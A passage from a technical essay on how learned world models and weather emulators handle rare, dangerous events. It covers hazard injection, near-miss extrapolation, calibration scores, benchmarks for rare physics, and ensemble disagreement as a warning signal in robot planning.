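|---|---|---|
| Vista, an earlier driving model | 5.68 | 1.89 |
| ReSim without simulated data | 1.47 | 1.18 |
| ReSim | 1.13 | 0.86 |
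| Real video | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The simulated clips reduced the error by about a quarter in tests on ordinary human driving. For dangerous actions, the evidence is that people who compared generated videos preferred ReSim's for realism and for following the requested path. Viewers can tell more easily whether the car left the road than whether a real car would have skidded, stopped or rolled over.

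Random steering adds rare actions, not rare outcomes of ordinary actions, so the extra clips don't require a correction to outcome probabilities. But they won't show that a tyre bursts once in 1,000 normal trips unless someone has programmed the burst and its rate into the simulator. Wang and colleagues note that a physics simulator may come with explicit assumptions about where it is valid, whereas a learned simulator depends on its data and how well it generalises. A model such as ReSim depends on the physics simulator's assumptions as well as its own data and generalisation, because it has to apply what it learned from simulated crashes to real scenes.

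### Writing the hazard into the model

An engineer who already knows about a hazard can add it directly. If $\hat T$ is the learned model and $F$ is a hand-written description of the fall, the combined model is

$$\hat T_{\text{new}}(s' \mid s,a) = (1-q)\,\hat T(s' \mid s,a) + q\,F(s' \mid s,a),$$

where $q$ can depend on the state and action. Physical law supplies much of $F$. Ignoring air resistance, a 10-metre fall takes 1.4 seconds and ends at 14 metres per second. Physics does not supply $q$, which depends on the stones.

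The log can at least provide an upper bound on $q$. If $n$ independent crossings include no fall, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the risk is about $3/n$. After 1,000 safe crossings this is 0.003, which gives the shortcut a value of −29, so the robot takes the detour. The limit would drop below 1 in 10,000, making the shortcut acceptable, only after about 30,000 safe crossings. If the engineer used this kind of limit for every action, the robot could hardly try anything new. The written rule avoids this by adding the extra risk only at places with a drop.

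This approach covers only hazards that someone has thought of. A language model could help list them, since its training data describes many accidents. But general knowledge is less useful for the peculiarities of a site, such as the unmentioned wall in Aguilar Martín's cart experiment.

### Hazards from pretrained video models

Some developers now generate footage of rare and dangerous events. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) describes adding simulated collisions, roadway departures and aggressive manoeuvres to a driving model's training data, along with rare driving events generated by an open-source video diffusion model. The video model can work from text alone, from the first frame of a real clip, or from one second of real video, adding a new hazard while keeping the scene and the traffic.

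Such clips, like Waymo's tornado, show that a model can depict an event, but an engineer needs separate evidence that the event unfolds correctly and occurs at the right rate. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images may hide causal and physical errors. A generated video of the robot's fall might look convincing even if the robot reached the ground in half a second instead of 1.4 seconds, and a world model trained on that clip would learn the wrong timing. The frequency of falls it learned would also reflect how many clips the engineer requested.

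*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that pretraining can help a world model generate failures absent from its fine-tuning data. The paper's robot world model, Prophet, generates video from a starting image and a sequence of actions. After fine-tuning on successful demonstrations from the BRIDGE dataset, it still generated failures, such as a gripper that stopped short of its target or drifted away after contact.

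Only Prophet's fine-tuning was limited to successes. The model started from Cosmos-Predict2, a general video model, and then trained on more than 31 million sampled robot trajectories. Those trajectories could have taught it how objects respond to grippers across many robots and scenes, and may have included failed attempts. A missed grasp also combines familiar events, since the gripper closes on air and the object stays where it was, whereas a log of safe crossings contains no events that combine into a ledge giving way.

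Zhang and colleagues illustrate the imagined failures with example videos, which do not show whether the failures occur at the right rate. Training three policies in Prophet's rollouts raised their average success on four real tasks by 25 to 30 percentage points, which is indirect evidence that the rollouts are useful. But those policies had failed about half the time or more before this training, so the gains concern common, harmless failures. The larger errors of the success-only model in *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* are another reason for caution.

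Prophet also learned to predict help that the robot would not normally receive. The people who recorded the demonstrations sometimes adjusted an object partway through, and Prophet's rollouts sometimes included similar adjustments. A model trained on carefully supervised robots could likewise predict rescues that won't happen after deployment.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses come from the agent's own environment, so they can help estimate how often catastrophes would occur there. Suppose the robot falls only when it steps over the edge, and its distance from the edge follows a Gaussian with a mean of 31 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. In 1,000 crossings, about 18 come within 10 centimetres of the edge. Extending the same curve to zero gives a fall probability of about 0.001 per crossing, even if the log contains no falls.

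That estimate assumes that the curve continues unchanged up to the edge and that nothing else causes falls. A raised kerb would stop the robot's foot and reduce the risk to almost zero. If loose stones cause the falls, a robot that always walks 31 centimetres from the edge can still fall, and its distance from the edge does not predict the risk. The engineer therefore has to know what causes falls before using near misses to estimate their rate.

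A flexible model without that knowledge may underestimate the danger of near misses, because every near miss in its log ended safely. If drivers always braked in time, for example, the model may learn that a car cutting in is harmless. Recording the evasive action helps only if the model can correctly predict what would have happened without that action.

Engineers can also turn a recorded near miss into a collision by changing another vehicle's path. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) reports that the result depends heavily on the original scene. If the vehicle isn't already close enough to the target, it either has to drive with unrealistic aggression to reach it or never creates a dangerous situation.

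Some hazards have almost no near misses. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the change from safe to unsafe is nearly instantaneous. They suggest training the dynamics model on data from dropping plastic cups. The model can learn from this data that opening the gripper releases the cup, but the engineer still has to supply the fact that porcelain breaks.

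## Testing whether a learned simulator reproduces rare events

A model that has learned about falls may still generate too few of them, too many, or the wrong kind. To check for these errors, an engineer has to compare the model's imagined crossings with real ones, but real falls are scarce.

### Comparing the model with the ledge

The engineer first defines the event so that the same test applies to recorded and imagined crossings, for example "the robot ends more than 2 metres below the path within three seconds". If a program detects falls from video, even one false alarm per 1,000 safe crossings doubles the apparent fall rate, so the engineer should test the detector on real footage with known outcomes before relying on its counts.

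The real and imagined crossings should start in the same states and use the same actions. Suppose the robot never falls in dry weather, falls twice in every 1,000 rainy crossings, and crosses equally often in both conditions. A model that gives every crossing a risk of 0.001 matches the overall rate, but planning with it would not show that waiting for dry weather is safer.

The engineer then counts the falls and calculates an interval for their true rate. If crossings are independent and one in 1,000 recorded crossings ended in a fall, the 95 per cent intervals are:

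| Recorded crossings | Recorded falls | Plausible falls per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 0.2 to 2.9 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

Imagined crossings take little compute, so the precision of the comparison depends mostly on the real log. With three falls in 3,000 crossings, the upper end of the confidence interval for the true rate is about 14 times the lower end. The whole interval is still above 0.1 falls per 1,000 crossings, the rate at which the shortcut and the detour are equally good, so the count is precise enough to choose the detour. If crossings on the same day tend to have the same outcome, the intervals should be wider, and the engineer can estimate them by resampling whole days.

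The imagined falls should also resemble real ones in depth, duration, damage and what led up to them. For each real fall, the engineer can calculate what share of the imagined falls from the same state are shallower. If the model is right about depth, these shares spread evenly between 0 and 1. If most are close to 1, the imagined falls are too shallow.

### Reliability diagrams, tail scores and return periods

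When predicted risk varies between crossings, a reliability diagram shows whether the predictions match the observed rates. The engineer groups crossings by predicted risk and plots each group's observed fall rate against the prediction. Accurate predictions lie on the diagonal. An invented log might give these counts:

| Predicted risk | Crossings | Falls predicted | Falls observed | 95% interval for the true risk |
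|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 to 2.6 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 30 | 2.0 to 4.3 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 0.4 to 1.7 in 100 |

The model clearly understates the risk in the middle group, while the other two groups are consistent with its predictions. The diagram needs logarithmic axes because all three points would fall in the same corner on linear axes from 0 to 1. The whole log contains 45 falls against 25 predicted, an occurrence ratio of 1.8.

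The Brier score summarises such predictions in one number. It is the average of $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the fall happened and 0 if it did not, and its expected value is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

For $p = 0.001$, the correct model scores 0.000999 and a model with no falls scores 0.001. An engineer could easily overlook this 0.1 per cent difference. The omission is much clearer from a count of 20 real falls and no imagined ones.

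For outcomes that vary in size, such as the depth of a drop, forecasters often use the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If $F(z)$ is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most $z$, and $y$ is the real outcome, a version that covers only the tail above a threshold $t$ is

$$\int_t^\infty \big(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2 \, dz,$$

where the indicator is 1 if $y \le z$ and 0 otherwise. This adds up the Brier scores for exceeding every threshold above $t$, so it covers how often large outcomes occur and how large they are. With $t$ at 2 metres, ordinary variation in the robot's height no longer affects the score. But the score still squares small probabilities, and leaving out the fall again changes it by only 0.1 per cent.

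Scoring the model only on crossings that ended in a fall is misleading. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that scoring forecasts only on the extremes that occurred ignores false alarms, so it rewards a model for predicting extremes regardless of how likely they are. A model that predicted a fall on every crossing of the ledge would get a perfect score. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

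A return-period plot shows the size of events against their return period, the average time between events at least that large. In a 40-year record, the largest event has an estimated return period of about 40 years and the second largest about 20. The engineer plots the record and the model on the same axes. If the model's curve is lower, its extremes are too mild.

The far end of the real curve is based on only one or two events. A simulator can run for 10,000 imagined years, and *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines an emulator with a sampling method that reaches rare events sooner. But a 40-year record can't confirm that an event happens once in 10,000 years. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, use the term "gray swans" for extremes that are plausible but have never been observed. In their weather model, small changes to Hurricane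 Fiona's starting conditions produced a storm that turned west like Hurricane Sandy, with a central pressure over 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. We can't determine how often such a storm should occur by counting observed cases.

### What weather emulators reveal about extremes

Weather emulators are learned simulators of the atmosphere. They don't take actions as input, but researchers can test them against decades of observations, which contain many more extreme events than any robot log. Most emulators train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather.

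Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, retrained the weather emulator FourCastNet on data without any cyclones of Category 3 or above. Its accuracy on global weather hardly changed, but it could not accurately forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed the strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the emulator still had some skill at forecasting them there. It apparently transferred what it learned from strong cyclones in other basins, but it could not extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones.

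In April 2026, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that physics-based models forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than AI models. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the study compared two different kinds of forecast. The AI models were trained on squared error, so each predicted an average of the possible outcomes. Averaging mutes extremes, just as averaging one 10-metre fall with 999 cases of no fall gives a 1-centimetre dip. The physics model predicted a single possible outcome, which can be as extreme as real weather.

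Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of alternative forecasts from the same start. The ensembles came from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), WeatherGen (the operational version of the diffusion model GenCast) and WeatherGen's successor, WeatherNext 2. They counted a record whenever the temperature at a land location in 2022 exceeded that location's 1979–2017 maximum for the same month and hour. The first two columns of results cover forecasts three days ahead, and the last covers forecasts from half a day to five days ahead.

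| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for records | Observed records ÷ predicted records | Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF physics model | baseline | 1.48 | 39–45% |
| The same, statistically corrected | 14% | 0.72 | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | about 0.95 | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | about 0.97 | 9–17% |

The corrected physics ensemble missed about as few records as the AI ensembles, but it did so by predicting too many records. Counting only missed records would not reveal these false alarms.

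The result also depends on which dataset is treated as the truth. ERA5 contains about 623,000 record-breaking cases for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 are in both. The table uses the operational analysis, which was also used to fine-tune the AI models. Against ERA5, the AI models' advantage was inconsistent, and the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead. Against 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, by 7 and 10 per cent at three days. But 50 to 52 per cent of station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

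By October 2026 the dispute had shifted from the forecasts to how to score them. A paper by Biegert, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues compares three single-forecast AI models with ECMWF's physics model on record heat, cold and wind. The physics model tended to score better when only records that had happened were counted, and the AI models generally scored better when false alarms were also penalised. The AI models predicted too few extremes, while the physics model raised more false alarms. One of the weighted scores penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, so it also treats the two errors unequally.

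Biegert and colleagues also split the scores into calibration (whether predictions match observed values on average) and discrimination (how well they separate different outcomes). The model that assigns the same risk in rain and dry weather is calibrated overall but has no discrimination. Most of the differences between the weather models came from calibration, which statistical adjustment can often improve. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes making that adjustment before scoring the tail.

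Probabilistic emulators appear to be at least as good as the physics ensemble for record heat. This does not contradict Sun and colleagues, because a temperature can be a record in one place while the training data contain similar heat elsewhere. Wessel and colleagues also say their results do not rule out problems with extrapolation.

The evidence on tropical cyclones is more mixed. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested emulators on 178 storms. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilistic forecasts of storm location than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms they could score in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated peak winds, even after fine-tuning on operational data with stronger winds. The emulators may have learned this error from ERA5, their main training source, which understates cyclone winds.

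The simulated storms also realistically paired stronger winds with lower central pressure. The rank correlation between the two was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the operational data. A model can therefore reproduce the relationship between variables even when their magnitudes are wrong. The study included only storms that had occurred, so it can't be used to estimate how often the emulators predict cyclones that never form.

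Unusual behaviour can also be harder to predict than intensity. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an earlier emulator that makes single forecasts, predicted cyclone tracks better than physics models overall but did worse on rare sudden turns.

### Two futures from one starting state

*World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) presents TailWorld, a benchmark of simulated collisions that controls how often an event appears, which weather researchers can't do with the historical record. In its two-dimensional scenes, a disc hits a movable pillar. The objects always look the same, but their bounciness and relative mass vary, and these determine what happens after the collision.

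The model receives a video of a collision that demonstrates the current physical rule. It then gets half a second of a new scene, before any collision, and has to predict the next five seconds. The benchmark calculates two futures from that starting state, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule that was common in training. When the demonstrated rule is rare, a prediction closer to the future under the common rule suggests that the rules' frequency in training influenced the model more than the video did.

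Rare rules make up 5 per cent of the training samples in every version. Common rules make up 5, 20 or 80 per cent (1, 4 or 16 times as much), and other cases fill the remainder. The model is therefore always trained on the same expected number of rare examples. But as the share of common rules rises, the share of other cases falls from 90 to 15 per cent, so any loss of accuracy could partly come from less varied training data.

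Xiao and colleagues illustrate the bias toward the common rule with predictions from MaNGO, an earlier method. After the collision, MaNGO's predicted path was closer to the path under the common rule than to the true path. This single example shows that the bias can occur, but not how large it is on average.

Their own method, RIFT, describes each rule by a vector $z$ and predicts the next positions as

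$$\text{next position} = p_t + (p_t - p_{t-1}) + b_t + A_t z.$$

Here $p_t$ is the current position, and the bracket repeats the last movement, so the motion continues at constant velocity. A network computes the corrections $b_t$ and $A_t$ from the current situation, and only the last term depends on the rule. RIFT compares the video with a library of rules from training, adjusts each one to fit, and selects the rule $e$ with the lowest value of

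$$E_e - \tau \log n_e.$$

$E_e$ is low when the adjusted rule explains the video well and stays close to its library version. $n_e$ is the number of times the rule appeared in training, and $\tau$ sets how much this count affects the choice. With $\tau = 1$, a rule that appeared one-sixteenth as often as another needs an $E_e$ lower by $\log 16 \approx 2.8$ to be chosen. With $\tau = 0$, frequency has no direct effect on the choice. An engineer can change $\tau$ without retraining.

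| Error | RIFT | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 2D position, average (metres) | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 2D position, final (metres) | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 2D momentum | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 3D position, average (metres) | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3D position, final (metres) | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 3D kinetic energy | 0.0059 | 0.0057 |

RIFT roughly halved the average position error, though GEPS did slightly better than RIFT on 2D momentum and 3D energy. These figures combine rare and common rules, so they don't show how much of the gain came from rare rules.

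Setting $\tau$ to zero can also be wrong when the video is ambiguous and the training frequencies match those in deployment, because the common rule is then more likely. RIFT suits hazards that the robot can detect from recent evidence, such as a stone that has already wobbled. It selects one rule and predicts one future, so it can't represent a fall that happens unpredictably once in 1,000 crossings.

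### Changing one physical condition

Physical laws allow a similar test without a library of rules. A car braking from speed $v$ on a road with friction $\mu$ stops in a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. From 20 metres per second, that is about 25 metres at $\mu = 0.8$ and 102 metres on a slippery road at $\mu = 0.2$. If slippery roads are rare in the training data, a model might generate a 25-metre stop on both roads.

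*Imagined Rollouts Are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) argues that current world models tend to make this kind of error. "Kinematic" here means that the model continues patterns of position and speed without reproducing the effects of forces, mass and friction. The paper draws on four earlier driving studies, two of them by members of the same team, but its new measurements come from a DreamerV3 model on a simulated two-legged walker.

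One study varied floor friction from 0.1 to 1.7 and measured how far each predicted step departed from motion at constant velocity. In the physics simulator, this departure grew as friction fell. The walker's reward dropped from about 650 at a friction of 0.5 to about 200 at 0.1. In imagined rollouts of 64 steps, the departure showed no statistically significant change across the range.

The model received only five observations before each rollout, which is less than one stride. Those observations may not have revealed how slippery the floor was, in which case even a model with perfect physics could not have accounted for it. Schäfer and colleagues acknowledge this and propose giving the model more observations or the friction value itself. The experiment shows that the rollouts did not reflect the floor's friction, but it does not show why.

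In *VehDyn*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) provide a direct test on driving. They combined a visual simulator with a detailed model of tyres and suspension, and varied friction, speed, vehicle, manoeuvre, scene and lighting independently. They then trained 11 video models on the resulting clips, tested a twelfth without that training, and recovered each car's motion from the generated video.

Ten of the 12 models came within 20 per cent of the real simulator's score for following the right path. A second score measured whether models obeyed the limits of tyre grip and responded correctly to changed conditions. The best model, DrivingWorld, reached 91.6 per cent of the simulator's score on this measure, and nine models reached 78 per cent or less. Image quality was a poor predictor of this second score, as DrivingWorld ranked ninth on the two visual benchmarks combined.

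The separate measures are more informative than the total. The model Epona ordered the effects of changing conditions correctly, but only 39 per cent of its frames showed motion within the available grip. The simulator's own videos scored 90 per cent on that check, so some apparent violations come from errors in recovering motion from video. The driving models also received the car's path or poses as input. If that input already reflected the road's friction, their scores may overstate how well they predict friction's effects.

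The title of Schäfer and colleagues' paper claims more than these results support. Driving models respond to friction to some extent, but a correct path and realistic images do not show that they respond by the right amount.

### Searching for conditions that break the model

Someone has to choose the conditions for all these tests. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) automate that choice in *Where World Models Break*. Their method, BASIN-LENS, searches ordinary, valid inputs for ones that cause severe prediction errors. An input might be a goal and the starting positions of a robot and an object. The search does not alter pixels or create impossible states.

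BASIN-LENS ranks candidate inputs from two sources in a single list. The first source is a statistical model that estimates the error across the whole input space and suggests inputs where the error is likely to be high or is still uncertain. The second changes one setting at a time in the worst inputs found so far. BASIN-LENS then runs the top-ranked candidate in both the world model and the real environment with eight random seeds. The candidate's score is the average of the four largest errors, minus a penalty if little happens in the run.

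The main test used PushT, in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, with 12,016 possible inputs and a search budget of 64. BASIN-LENS found an error above a fixed severity threshold in 54.7 per cent of searches, compared with 40.6 per cent for a standard method that used only the statistical model and 10.9 per cent for random search. The difference from the standard method was not statistically significant at this severity threshold ($p = 0.061$), but BASIN-LENS did significantly better on the average worst error found.

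A search that keeps the largest errors will partly select inputs that had unlucky seeds, so Shi and colleagues retested the inputs with new seeds. The average error was 1.311, modestly higher than the 1.186 for the default starting position. In another test, inputs one small step away from the worst cases had an average error of 1.252, about twice that of inputs near random ones. Many of the failures therefore occupy a region rather than a single point.

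The advantage depended on the task. On Atari games, where the inputs were sequences of similar actions, random search or a standard method did best. Testers could also use Hansen and Wang's warning signals to choose inputs without first running the real environment.

BASIN-LENS finds conditions where the model fails but does not estimate how common those conditions are. It is also better at finding systematic errors than rare outcomes. Eight runs on the ledge would include a real fall less than 1 per cent of the time, so the search would probably score the ledge as safe. An engineer could use BASIN-LENS to find suspicious starting states and then count the outcomes from those states in a much larger sample.

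### Does a correct ranking of policies mean correct failure rates?

Evaluators often use a learned simulator to compare policies, which seems to require less accuracy than predicting a failure rate. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* tested this with eight versions of a robot policy on five tabletop tasks. Each version ran in the video model from the same 80 scene and instruction combinations used in the real tests, and people judged whether each eight-second video showed success.

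The simulator ranked the policies accurately, and its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. But the predicted rates were consistently lower, so the simulator overstated ordinary failures. The paper also shows an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper handles another, and lists contact with small objects as a remaining difficulty.

A correct ranking or a high correlation doesn't show that the predicted failure rates are accurate. Suppose three policies cause accidents on 1, 2 and 4 of every 1,000 runs, and the simulator predicts 1, 2 and 4 of every 100. The ranking and correlation are perfect, but every predicted rate is ten times too high. If the predicted rates were instead a tenth of the true rates, the ranking would still be perfect, and the evaluator might approve all three policies.

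A ranking by overall success can also miss accidents. Suppose one policy completes 90 per cent of its tasks but breaks something once in 1,000 runs, while another completes 80 per cent and never breaks anything. A simulator that never produces breakages can still rank the two correctly by success. For each policy, the paper's ranking measure takes the largest real difference that the simulator reverses, then averages these differences over the policies. If the measure were applied to accident rates that differ by 0.001, reversing their order would add at most 0.001 to the score.

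The study also had too few real trials to check accident rates as low as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, 80 runs of a policy would contain no accidents 92 per cent of the time, and even 1,600 runs would contain none 20 per cent of the time.

The simulator was more directly useful for finding hazards. The team edited dangerous objects or people into the scenes and looked for unsafe behaviour. In the generated videos, the robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors still on the keyboard when told to close the laptop. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props. This confirms that the policy can behave unsafely in such scenes, but the team chose the scenes for their hazards, so the results can't be used to estimate how often the policy would behave this way in normal use.

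In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues add that such evaluations depend on whether the simulator covers the relevant conditions and is independent enough of the policy. A policy and a simulator trained on the same successful demonstrations may share a blind spot. For example, if the demonstrations include no falls, the policy may walk onto a ledge and the simulator may show it crossing safely.

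## Using ensemble disagreement to flag hazardous transitions

A single model gives little indication of where its training log had too little data. If an engineer trains several models on the same log, differences between their predictions can show where the data didn't determine the answer. Ensemble disagreement is a popular warning signal because it requires no new crossings of the ledge. However, it measures how poorly the models have learned a transition, so it can be low for a dangerous transition that they have learned well.

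### How PETS trains and uses an ensemble

PETS trains $B$ separate networks, and Chua and colleagues found that five were enough for all their tasks. It trains each network on a bootstrap sample of $N$ transitions, drawn at random with replacement from a log of $N$ transitions. Some transitions appear several times in a network's sample, and any given transition has about a 37 per cent chance of being left out.

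Network $b$ then learns a Gaussian with mean $\mu_b$ and variance $\sigma_b^2$ for each state and action, using the likelihood loss described earlier. The ensemble's prediction is the average of the $B$ distributions, and its variance splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \sigma_b^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{B}\sum_b (\mu_b - \bar\mu)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

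Here $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. Suppose half the networks predict that the robot ends at the height of the path and the other half predict 1 metre below it, all with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. Then the aleatoric part is 0.01 and the epistemic part is 0.25.

To score a plan, PETS simulates 20 copies of the robot, called particles, starting from the current state. At each step, it samples each particle's next state from the Gaussian predicted by one network in the ensemble. In one variant, a particle switches to a randomly chosen network at every step. In the other, it keeps the same network for the whole rollout, so aleatoric uncertainty can be measured as the variance among particles that share a network, and epistemic uncertainty as the variance between the networks' particle averages.

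The planner averages reward over all particles, so disagreement alone does not lower a plan's score. Twenty particles would also usually miss a rare fall, even if every network gave it the correct probability.

### Three logs of the ledge

To see what disagreement measures, suppose each network outputs the probability of a fall directly and fits its training set perfectly. Then neither the Gaussian nor the number of particles can cause the ensemble to miss the fall.

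In the first log, the robot made 1,000 crossings and never fell. No bootstrap sample can contain a fall, so all five networks learn $q = 0$ and give the shortcut the same value, +1.

The second log has one fall in 1,000 crossings. Each network's training sample has a 0.37 probability of omitting it. The shortcut's predicted value is +1 if the sample omits the fall, −9 if it contains one copy, and −19 if it contains two. With five networks, there is an 89 per cent chance that only some of the samples contain the fall. Averaging the predictions works well here, because the robot takes the detour unless all five samples omit the fall, which happens less than 1 per cent of the time.

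The third log has 100 falls in 100,000 crossings. Each sample contains about 100 falls, give or take 10, so the networks again make similar predictions, this time about a real hazard.

| Log | Networks' fall probabilities, per 1,000 crossings | Average value of the shortcut | Typical disagreement about that value | Predicted standard deviation of one crossing's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crossings, no falls | all 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
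| 1,000 crossings, 1 fall | mostly 0, 1 or 2 | about −9 | 10 | 316 |
| 100,000 crossings, 100 falls | about 0.9 to 1.1 | about −9 | 1 | 316 |

A rule that rejects any action whose disagreement exceeds 5 units would reject the shortcut only with the second log. With the third log, the robot has to rely on the predicted loss. Disagreement therefore shows that a transition is poorly known, not that it is dangerous. If a bird landed on the ledge once in 1,000 crossings, the ensemble's models would disagree about the probability of a landing as much as they do about the probability of the single fall.

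Agreement does not prove that the fall probability is well known either, as the first log shows. After 1,000 safe crossings, a Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior on the fall probability would still have an uncertainty of about 10 units. Bootstrapping gives zero uncertainty because it only resamples the log, which contains no falls.

The result also depends on how the engineer builds the ensemble and measures disagreement. Many ensembles skip the resampling and differ only in their random starting weights. Every network then trains on the single fall in the second log, and they agree if they all fit it well. With Gaussian networks that predict height, a copy of the fall lowers the mean by only 1 centimetre, which is easy to miss among 10 centimetres of ordinary noise. Comparing predicted fall probabilities, or whole distributions, makes the difference easier to see.

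### Unfamiliar states

Disagreement is instead meant to help when the robot considers a state or action unlike anything in its log. Training makes the networks' predictions converge only near the data. Elsewhere, the predictions depend on each network's starting weights and training samples, so they tend to diverge. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this idea.

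Chua and colleagues illustrated ensemble disagreement by fitting networks to 2,000 noisy points from a sine curve, with a gap in the middle of the data. The networks agreed near the points and tended to disagree far from them. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the trained ensemble was also less certain about extreme speeds, which were rare in the data.

*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) provides a more demanding test, using a published model of a four-legged robot. The model predicts 45 physical quantities, such as joint positions and speeds, and uses disagreement among five predictors to penalise uncertain behaviour. Over rollouts of 100 steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.90, where 1 would mean both gave the predictions the same order. Disagreement also ranked errors better than the number of steps ahead each prediction was. That result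 held for Singh's own models on recordings they had not trained on.

However, the disagreement was far too small. Only 4.6 per cent of errors over those 100 steps fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for an accurate Gaussian. Multiplying the spread by a suitable factor for each forecast length largely corrected this, but only 84 per cent of errors then fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95 per cent. Large errors were still more common than the ensemble predicted, which matters most when studying rare failures.

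These results give some reason to expect the networks to disagree about the ledge in the example of the robot that has always taken the detour. But the networks could still agree if the ledge looks enough like the ordinary path, since they may all apply the same pattern they learned from the path.

### Biased Dreams

The evidence is less favourable for models that predict latent states from images. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the recurrent model used in Dreamer on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making three robots run or hop. They trained versions with Gaussian and categorical latent states, using five random seeds for each model. A separate ensemble of five networks learned to predict the next latent state.

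They then collected 50-step rollouts and, for each training run, chose the ten starting states with the lowest disagreement and the ten with the highest. They added a decoder to read the robot's body position from the latent state, and ran the same actions in the physics simulator to measure how far each imagined position was from the simulator's.

The error kept growing from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Disagreement stayed low throughout the familiar cases, and it began high in the unfamiliar ones but soon fell to the same level. The imagined rewards were systematically higher than those the same actions earned in the simulator, but the model predicted rewards accurately when it received a real image at every step.

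Some of the fall in disagreement is expected, because states chosen for unusually high disagreement will often be followed by more ordinary ones. That doesn't explain why the error grew while disagreement was low. Berger and colleagues propose that the latent model pulls rollouts toward states that were common in training. Once a rollout reaches one of these states, the networks' predictions of the next step agree, and they may be correct about what usually follows that latent state, but the real robot is in a different state. In tasks where the trained agent usually does well, the familiar states also tend to have high rewards, which would explain the optimism.

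In an imagined rollout on the ledge, the robot might step over the edge and reappear on the path a few steps later. Ensemble disagreement might rise briefly at the edge and then return to normal, so an engineer who checks only the end of the rollout, or the average over 50 steps, could miss the rise.

By contrast, a state-based ensemble's rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable on a similar running task, and its disagreement stayed high, so the fault was visible. The evidence for the pull is a set of two-dimensional plots of rollouts from the best training run for each task, and Berger and colleagues present the pull as an observation rather than a firm finding. The measurements of error and disagreement do not depend on those plots.

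*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) found a related weakness in a different image-based model on a running task. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when actions came from a trained policy, but 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, when actions were random. Imagined states moved toward the training data, but the study did not establish the full pattern specified in advance as evidence of a pull toward that data.

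Vakalis also tried combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking of errors for the original model but slightly worsened it for two other model families, where disagreement alone remained informative, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.42. Any such combination therefore needs rechecking before use with a new model.

### A safety filter for unfamiliar transitions

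*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses ensemble disagreement to decide when to override a robot's actions. Its system, UNISafe, starts with a Dreamer model trained on recordings with labelled failures. A separate ensemble of five or ten networks predicts the next latent state. Disagreement $u$ is the entropy (a measure of spread) of the networks' averaged distribution minus the average entropy of their individual distributions. This follows the same logic as the variance split but compares whole distributions.

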